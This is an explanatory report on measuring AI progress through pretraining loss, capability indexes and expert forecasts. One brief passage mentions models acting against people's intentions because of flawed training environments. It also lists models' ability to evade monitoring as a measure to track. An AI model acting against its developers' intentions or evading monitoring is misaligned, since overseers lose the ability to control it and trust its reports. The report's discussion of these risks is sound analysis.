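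Lower loss also doesn't always mean more correct predictions. Suppose one model gives the right word a 60% chance ten times in a row. Its top choice is right every time, and its loss is 0.51. Another model gives the right word a 99% chance nine times and a 20% chance once, when it gives a wrong word a much higher chance. Its top choice is wrong one time in ten, but its loss is only 0.17. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model of a common type is confident and correct on a long enough input, there is another input on which it is wrong but has a log-perplexity close to zero. Such cases matter less in an average over a large, varied text, but they are a reason not to treat loss as a test of accuracy.

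### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a very large body of data.

Compression and prediction are equivalent because an efficient code gives short labels to likely words and longer ones to unlikely words. A word with a probability of 1/2 needs one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 needs three. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would let a model compress the same text into about a sixth less space. Pachocki wants developers to use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

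The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. Its researchers already used this code to test GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by that model's team, quotes one member calling the internal codebase "still the best thing" for such tests, because they knew it was not public. Private code is less likely than benchmark questions to have leaked into the training data, but the results measure how well models predict one company's code, not text in general.

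overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures in OpenAI's post. The last column of the next table converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
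| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The change from 40% to 47% compounds over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token stretch of code about 3 million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

Even so, the figures don't show what a given loss allows a model to do. OpenAI could link the breakthrough in mathematics to a loss of 0.76 only after it had happened. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Equal falls in loss, though equal gains in prediction, may bring very different gains in ability.

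### METR's estimate of the speedup

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analyzed the 13 models in the record. Cotra and her colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded an unreleased OpenAI model.

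The speedup is surprising because standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, predict that each tenfold increase in computing power lowers loss by less than the one before.

The change in pace greatly affects forecasts. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of the range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities, would take about five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one.

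The factor of seven is much less certain than the speedup itself. METR later gave a range of about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The estimate is sensitive because it divides by the earlier rate of decline, which is close to zero. It also assumes that loss declined steadily in the earlier period, but the decline was uneven. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, roughly as much as METR's line falls in the whole period before the break. It then fell by only about 0.01 from GPT-4 to o3, two years later. Using GPT-4 and o3 as the baseline would give a speedup of more than twentyfold.

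Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the record may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. If each token covered 5% more text, a model that had really improved from 0.91 to 0.86 would appear to have reached only about 0.90. Progress before 2026 would then look slower than it was, and the later speedup larger. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Because every model predicts the same text, the small test set matters less for comparing models than for knowing whether the trend would hold on other text.

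### Faster research or a backlog?

The simplest explanation for the break is that OpenAI's researchers began finding improvements faster, perhaps with help from AI. Another is that improvements had built up for years before OpenAI used them in a new base model. Suppose research could have lowered loss by a steady 0.04 a year, but a company kept using a similar base model for three years while it improved other stages of training. If it then applied all four years of improvements in the fourth year, its loss would stay flat for three years and then fall by 0.16, so the chart would show a sharp break even though research had not sped up.

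Some of the evidence fits this second explanation. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, released 14 months later. So roughly a fifth of the fall in loss after February 2026 only brought OpenAI's main models to the level GPT-4.5 had already reached.

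Raschka had argued for some time that pretraining was not reaching a plateau, and describes it as important but boring work that got less attention than reinforcement learning. The new figures support his argument for 2026. For earlier years, they show a near-plateau in the models OpenAI released, though its researchers may have been able to build better ones.

Other evidence suggests that research did speed up. The loss kept falling through several releases after GPT-5.3, and the unreleased model's loss is lower still. Mowshowitz takes the record as further evidence that progress is accelerating. But a backlog could also last for several releases, so the strongest evidence would be a fall that continues well below the level a steady trend would have reached.

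The chart doesn't show how much computing power each model took to train. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power in place of dates. If loss fell along the old curve as OpenAI used more computing power, the improvement came from larger training runs. If it fell below that curve, the methods or the data got better.

For now, the record is good evidence that OpenAI's base models improved much faster in 2026 than in the previous three years, but it doesn't show that research sped up by a similar factor.

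### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 by sharing the company's own loss curve. It runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The November model has a much lower loss than earlier models and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability.

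The heights of the two companies' curves can't be compared, because each company uses its own text and units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes are comparable. For example, we can compare whether each company's loss fell faster in 2026 than before.

METR thinks that Anthropic's pretraining progress probably sped up too, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR suggests part of the difference lies in the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This fits the idea that a backlog explains part of OpenAI's speedup, since a company that had kept improving its base models would have a smaller backlog.

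Larger training runs are unlikely to explain all of Anthropic's progress. 机器之心 also quotes company co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, many of them far fewer. A limit on computing power alone would therefore miss efficiency improvements, which lower loss without a larger training run.

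### What loss leaves out

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure anything the model learns from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

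oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the losses and scores for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column shows Epoch AI's own values, rounded.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
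| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, probably because OpenAI built both on the same or a very similar base model. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. That is about a year and a half of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues estimated for the frontier, yet the two models' losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 even has a lower loss than o3, although o3 is clearly more capable on both indexes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

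Kaplan's other objections concern Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a speed limit. Companies would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan gave three drawbacks:

1. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so the limit would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
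2. Companies could evade the limit at almost no cost, for example by changing their training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed as capable.
3. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

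The second objection also matters for measuring pace. OpenAI's past figures are useful partly because no limit depended on them. If companies had a reason to report high losses, a flat curve could mean either that progress had stalled or that companies had learned to hide it. Kaplan proposes tracking three other measures alongside loss: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

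### Why the capability indexes show no matching break

Loss tends to improve along with other abilities, so a sharp break in loss should probably appear in measures of capability too. It does not appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in METR's capability index. On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested a reason in a short research note, which Techkoll describes. They think some models use additional output tokens better than others, for example by reasoning at length before answering. Improvements in this skill raise benchmark scores without changing the base model's loss, and both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly. They suggest that OpenAI's models have improved through both lower loss and better use of output tokens, in proportions that have changed over time.

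Suppose that before 2026, better base models added 1 point a year to an index and better use of output tokens added 12. If base models then added 7 points a year and better use of output tokens added 6, the contribution of base models would have grown sevenfold while the index kept rising by 13 points a year.

This explanation fits the earlier period well, since o3 improved greatly on GPT-4o with almost the same loss. For 2026 it requires a coincidence, because gains from output tokens must have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from one to the other. The indexes may also be too imprecise to show a modest speedup. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 159, with an interval from 156 to 166. A 50% speedup from 13 points a year would add only about 5 points in nine months, less than the width of that interval.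 METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports, and this one presents its explanation only as a possibility.

### No comparable series for image models

No developer appears to have published a comparable long series for image models. OpenAI's record measures how well GPT-4o's base model predicts code, not how well it draws. The first DALL-E predicted image tokens one at a time, so its loss could be calculated the same way, but only for its own set of tokens. Many later image models instead learn to remove noise from pictures, and their error depends on how much noise the developers add and how they compress the images. A series from DALL-E 2 to current models would need a measure of prediction error that works for all these designs.

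## Expert impressions and forecasts checked against results

People can't tell from prediction error what a new model will be like to use, so most judge a release by trying it or reading a review. These impressions depend heavily on which older model the reviewer compares the new one with. Experts also forecast how fast models will improve, and their forecasts are easier to check when they wrote them down in advance.

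### DALL-E 3 in October 2023

When DALL-E 3 came out, Platformer advised readers who wanted to understand how quickly AI was improving to try an image generator rather than ChatGPT. The reviewer, who had been captivated by DALL-E 2, had used DALL-E 3 for several weeks and received a briefing from two OpenAI employees.

Measurements also show that DALL-E 3 was better, but most suggest a less dramatic change. OpenAI's ratings imply that people would choose DALL-E 3's image over DALL-E 2's about 69% of the time. People trying to copy a picture did only slightly better with DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2, and DALL-E 3 passed two of the five prompts in the Alexander–Vitor bet. The reviewer was comparing it with an 18-month-old model from a company whose images had barely improved in the meantime. A regular Midjourney user would have noticed a smaller improvement, since OpenAI's own raters only slightly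 preferred DALL-E 3's style to Midjourney's.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

GPT-5 got a much cooler reception. A launch-day article, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), described a "downshift" in the AI industry from giant leaps to incremental gains. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* quotes New Scientist as saying the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times as asking whether AI was hitting a wall. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford called the model an incremental step on benchmarks and "meh" to experts, but almost exactly on trend.

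The New Scientist writer told Obsolete that models released years apart were hard to compare, and cited two benchmarks as examples of a smaller gain. The table also includes METR's original time horizons.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44% | 86% | a few points higher |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| 50% time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

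GPT-4 gained 67 points on HumanEval, so later models could gain at most 33. Harder tests showed a much larger improvement. On SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-4 Turbo (late 2023) solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

Epoch AI calculates that time horizons grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Although the second gain was smaller, the pace hardly changed by this measure. Time horizons doubled 5.2 times in the 34 months before GPT-4, or once every 6.6 months, and 4.6 times in the 29 months before GPT-5, or once every 6.2 months.

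GPT-5 compares much less favorably with models released just before it. Wildeford noted that it scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-Bench Verified and below Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and that it roughly matched Google's and xAI's models on difficult science questions. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4 but only 3 above o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier.

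Both gains are about 10 points a year. GPT-5 was a small step from o3, as some reviewers said, but that was not evidence that progress had slowed.

### Why impressions differ

Obsolete argues that people compared GPT-5 with the best rival models of the previous few months, but remember GPT-4 as an advance on much older technology. Frequent releases also make each advance look smaller. OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If a 25-fold gain were spread evenly over the six steps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, each model would be only 1.7 times better than the last.

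The baseline also depends on which model a person used before. Wildeford estimated that 98% of ChatGPT users paid nothing, and thought GPT-5 was a bigger improvement for them than for experts. Subscribers who already used o3 had less to gain from it.

Easy tasks also hide improvements. GPT-5 took a slight lead on LMArena at launch, but Wildeford gave this little weight because current models already handle most voters' questions well enough. He compared the voters to people who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one. Obsolete adds that the largest recent gains were in programming and mathematics, where non-experts could not see them.

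Specialists don't always see the gains either. Wildeford reports that Daniel Litt, a professional mathematician who tests models, found no noticeable improvement in GPT-5's math. Research problems may have hidden the difference between o3 and GPT-5, as everyday questions do, because they were too hard for both models.

The launch probably made impressions of GPT-5 worse. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, OpenAI made GPT-5 the only option in ChatGPT without notice, and the router that chose between its fast and reasoning models failed immediately. OpenAI then restored the older models for paying users. When the router sent a hard question to the fast model, the user's impression of GPT-5 reflected the router's choice as much as the model's ability.

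The name GPT-5 also raised expectations. Wildeford thinks OpenAI should have given that name to o1, and Obsolete suggests the same of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. Either choice would have made the August release look like an ordinary update.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. The estimate fell from 25% to 15% because much larger training runs and far more reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps. The lower estimate did not last. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above expectations, and that Opus 4.6 exceeded them again.

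### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year. The longest time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours and 49 minutes, and extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because the recent trend might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

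Seven weeks later, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. Because the estimate was so imprecise, she looked at the tasks behind it. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. With ten months to go, she no longer found it very plausible that models would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess for December was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

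| Quantity | When she made the forecast | Her median for the end of 2026 | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | about one working week (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November) |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $100 billion by July, without xAI |

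The revenue in the last column comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

The January forecasts for capability were too low, although METR has since changed its tasks and Epoch AI has recalculated its index. The March guess could still prove too high. If horizons double every 110 days from GPT-6 Astra's release, they will reach about 85 hours, or just over two 40-hour working weeks, by the end of December.

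Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI probably couldn't do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four. One was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. AI has already surpassed that by proving major open problems. Another was to match top players at Slay the Spire 2. That forecast looks more likely to hold, since the best models still win far less often than top players at the hardest level of the original game.

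For the previous year, 2025, she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, so a forecaster who is too optimistic about benchmarks one year may be too pessimistic the next. She had underestimated 2025 revenue, forecasting $17 billion when the result was $30.5 billion.

### Larger panels

Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were part of a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. She came third among the 421 participants, whose answers Epoch AI helped analyze. The table compares the median forecasts, most made around the end of 2024, with the results a year later.

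| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult math) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

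The panel forecast benchmark results well, with errors in both directions, but did much worse on revenue. The survey's starting revenue figure was already out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the fastest growth many participants assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion.

An earlier panel's forecasts were much less accurate. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. The next table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

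| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four outcomes gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, but this assumes the outcomes were independent. They were not, because one general improvement in language models could raise every score, so the panel may have made one large mistake instead of four. The same people expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

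Across all 38 questions, individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

Panels have continued to underestimate AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, so the typical expert in effect extended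 the slower trend since 2019.

Todd, a writer on AI who also forecast for this panel, explains a similar mistake of his own. In August 2025, he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His early forecasts often took the midpoint between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, but extending the faster trend would have been more accurate. He also measured progress in percentage points, which led him to underestimate how quickly low scores can rise.

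Expertise in AI did not help much in forecasting its biggest successes in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, in which the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026.

### Two changes of mind in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

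Patel's main reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. He argues that AI research suits current models even better, because they are good at combining known ideas and trying repeatedly until a check succeeds. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mostly want any method that improves training. Patel accepts Toby Ord's point that models show little sign of asking powerful questions, but replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

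The argument is weakest for research that is hard to check. In METR's tests, even the newest models were only borderline competent at designing AI evaluations, which is part of AI research.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts in the same week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would rather keep only the AIs doing its research than only the best human researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029.

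Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speedup due to AI. From this they calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

A result that unlikely is a good reason to doubt the model, and the group could not establish why it had been wrong. The estimate behind the result is also uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI would have contributed a factor of only about 1.2. Patel cites the same METR assessment, so these two changes of mind are not independent evidence.

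### The case for slower progress

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about feedback. Kokotajlo thinks AI researchers will more likely than not keep improving AI with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, so that years of progress take months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a long chain of improvements is too weak.

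Benchmark scores can't easily settle the disagreement over when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI pointed out that people who expect it later may predict the same scores as people who expect it sooner, but consider those scores less meaningful. In the AI Digest's survey, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Accurate forecasts of next year's scores are therefore weak evidence that someone's expectations for 2040 are right.

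Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is more skeptical about scaling, meaning the use of ever more data and computing power. It asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, and published its latest report on November 10. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 12 panelists think new high-quality data is running short and computing power for frontier models costs too much. They also find no effect of AI in macroeconomic data.

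OpenAI's loss record, published twelve days later, shows base models improving much faster in 2026. This is consistent with the panel's view, since the panel expects further progress from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took relatively little computing power to train also fits that view. Scaling can reach a limit without progress slowing down if better methods compensate. The panelists warned that their report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

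### What judgment adds, and what distorts it

Experts can notice changes that no test measures. Wildeford found that GPT-5's writing got worse when it reasoned for longer, and knew of no good benchmark that would have shown this. Benchmarks are also biased toward tasks that are easy to check, and someone who uses a model for varied work can partly correct for this.

One person's work is a small sample. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) responds to a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel had described. Patel replied that he also uses it daily and has long argued that models are less useful because they can't learn as people do. AI can progress quickly on well-defined research problems while many ordinary jobs change little.

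The forecasts and opinions people hear depend on who is surveyed and what journalists quote. The AI Digest recruited participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. That makes their large underestimate of revenue more striking, but their accuracy on benchmarks is weak evidence about AI experts in general. Obsolete reports that the Financial Times quoted the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage on the shift toward practical applications, but left out his statement that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper added it after he complained.

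Company leaders have the clearest incentive to predict rapid progress, because they gain customers and investment if people expect it. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, January 2026) listed predictions for 2025 by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, none of which had come true. Todd, however, estimates that what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months, and that their forecasts were still closer than those of most independent forecasters.

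Forecasters have an incentive to be cautious, since cautious predictions are easier to get right. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* scores its own forecasts at 57% over eight years, counting partial successes as half. It notes that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how bold the predictions were, and in this case the forecasters also graded themselves.

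Lucky forecasts look wise in hindsight. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. Schmidt may have had good reasons, but if 100 people each made a different bold prediction with a 3% chance of coming true, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was right.

Forecasters can also find excuses for their errors in hindsight. Cotra first thought her 2025 revenue forecast was wrong because she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which did come to about $17 billion. She then realized that she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected, so the misreading did not explain the error.

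## Has progress accelerated? Trend breaks and rival explanations

Forecasts that extended the slower trend since 2019 turned out too low, which suggests that progress sped up at some point. Researchers test for this by looking for a trend break, a date when the slope of a fitted trend changes. Tests on the Epoch Capabilities Index and on METR's time horizons find one in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and METR finds another at Anthropic in late 2025. But changes in benchmarks, release schedules or which company leads can produce a similar change in slope.

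### The break in 2024

Ho and colleagues built a detector for acceleration using their index. The detector fits one straight line to the earlier record-setting models and another to the later ones, choosing the break date that gives the best fit. It flags an acceleration if the second line is more than twice as steep as the first.

On the real data, the software placed the break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, or about 8 and 16 points a year on Epoch AI's public scale. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the researchers' threshold.

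In tests on simulated data, when the pace of progress doubled across all models and the scores were moderately noisy, the detector reported the change within two to three months. When progress was steady, it falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Because the software can put the break at any date, a chance run of high scores is often enough to make the line after the break look steeper.

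The detector's false-alarm rate is 38%. Even if it catches every real acceleration, an alarm would raise the probability of acceleration from an initial 50% to only 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the detector to flag possible accelerations, not to confirm them.

The slopes also change as Epoch AI revises its data. It first estimated gains of about 8 points per year before the break and 15 after it. Its later estimates were 6 and 14, which raised the estimated speedup from 1.9 times to 2.3 times.

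Time horizons started growing faster at about the same time. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, puts their growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon in minutes is roughly *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is its capability in their units. By that formula, the index's two slopes correspond to horizons growing 3.7-fold and 12.7-fold a year, which agrees well with METR's figures.

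### Eight curves and four measures

A curve that can bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit is weak evidence of a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested how well different curves predicted data not used to fit them. For the index, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on models released in the next six months. They then added the next model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until they reached the end of the data.

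The comparison covered eight curves, from a single straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola (the fastest). The others included a line with one bend, an exponential, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

| Measure | Did progress accelerate? | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | Yes | The same |
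| Index of math benchmarks | Yes | The same |
| WeirdML V2 (unusual machine learning tasks) | No | One straight line |

On the first three measures, reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the study can't give a precise rate. The researchers also used the pair of lines already knowing that reasoning models would matter, which no forecaster knew in early 2024.

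The jump and the steeper slope have different implications. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, jumps by 10 when reasoning models arrive, and then keeps rising by 10 a year. From just before the jump to a year after it, the index gains 20 points, twice the old pace, although the pace is the same before and after the jump. A fit whose two lines must meet can't show a jump, so it spreads the jump over a period of faster growth that begins too early. This may be why Ho and colleagues' break falls several months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model.

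Epoch AI cautions that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power to answer each question.

The researchers suggest two reasons why WeirdML showed no acceleration. First, it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in training. Second, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break. The three other measures did accelerate, but they rely heavily on programming and math, where software can check the answers. The study is therefore good evidence of faster progress on that kind of work, but provides little evidence about other kinds.

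### Records, release dates and changing leaders

Trends in AI capability usually include only models that set a record when they came out. This can make progress appear to accelerate, because a record partly reflects luck. Suppose that all new models are equally good and that each score has a typical error of 2 points. If developers release one model in a quarter, its score will be right on average, but if they release ten, the best score will be about 3 points too high. A rise in the number of releases would then look like progress.

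More frequent releases can also make public models improve faster for a while, even if research does not speed up. Suppose the best model inside the laboratories improves steadily by 12 points a year. The best public model is on average 6 points behind if a new model comes out once a year, but only half a point behind if one comes out every month. During the switch from yearly to monthly releases, the best public model therefore gains an extra 5.5 points.

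Epoch AI checked for these effects by preparing the data in four ways:

1. It used only record-setting models.
2. It used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and left out minor variants.
3. It recorded the best available score on every day, so that a month with five releases counted no more than a month with one.
4. It drew straight lines between successive records, which removes most of the catching-up in the example above.

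The main conclusions held each time. But none of the four methods corrects for the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. If companies cut that delay from six months to two, the best publicly available models would show a one-time gain of four months' progress.

A total can also grow at an increasing rate when each of its parts grows at a constant one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue is an attractive measure because dollars have equal intervals and a true zero. But throughout this acceleration, OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with $100 million and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts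 with $10 million and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. As Todd points out, the industry's long-run growth would be faster only if Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year after becoming the larger company.

### Did the benchmarks bend the trend?

A more basic objection to the 2024 break is that the scales may not be able to show acceleration at all. Benchmark scores determine the order of models but not the size of the gaps between them. In the index, those sizes depend on the assumption that every benchmark has an S-curve of the same shape. If the shape could differ between benchmarks, the data would determine little more than the order of the models.

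IQ has the same weakness. Test makers rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition. That is a poor reason to think the two steps are the same amount of intelligence. Even a perfect scale for the odds of answering math questions correctly would not be a scale of mathematical ability.

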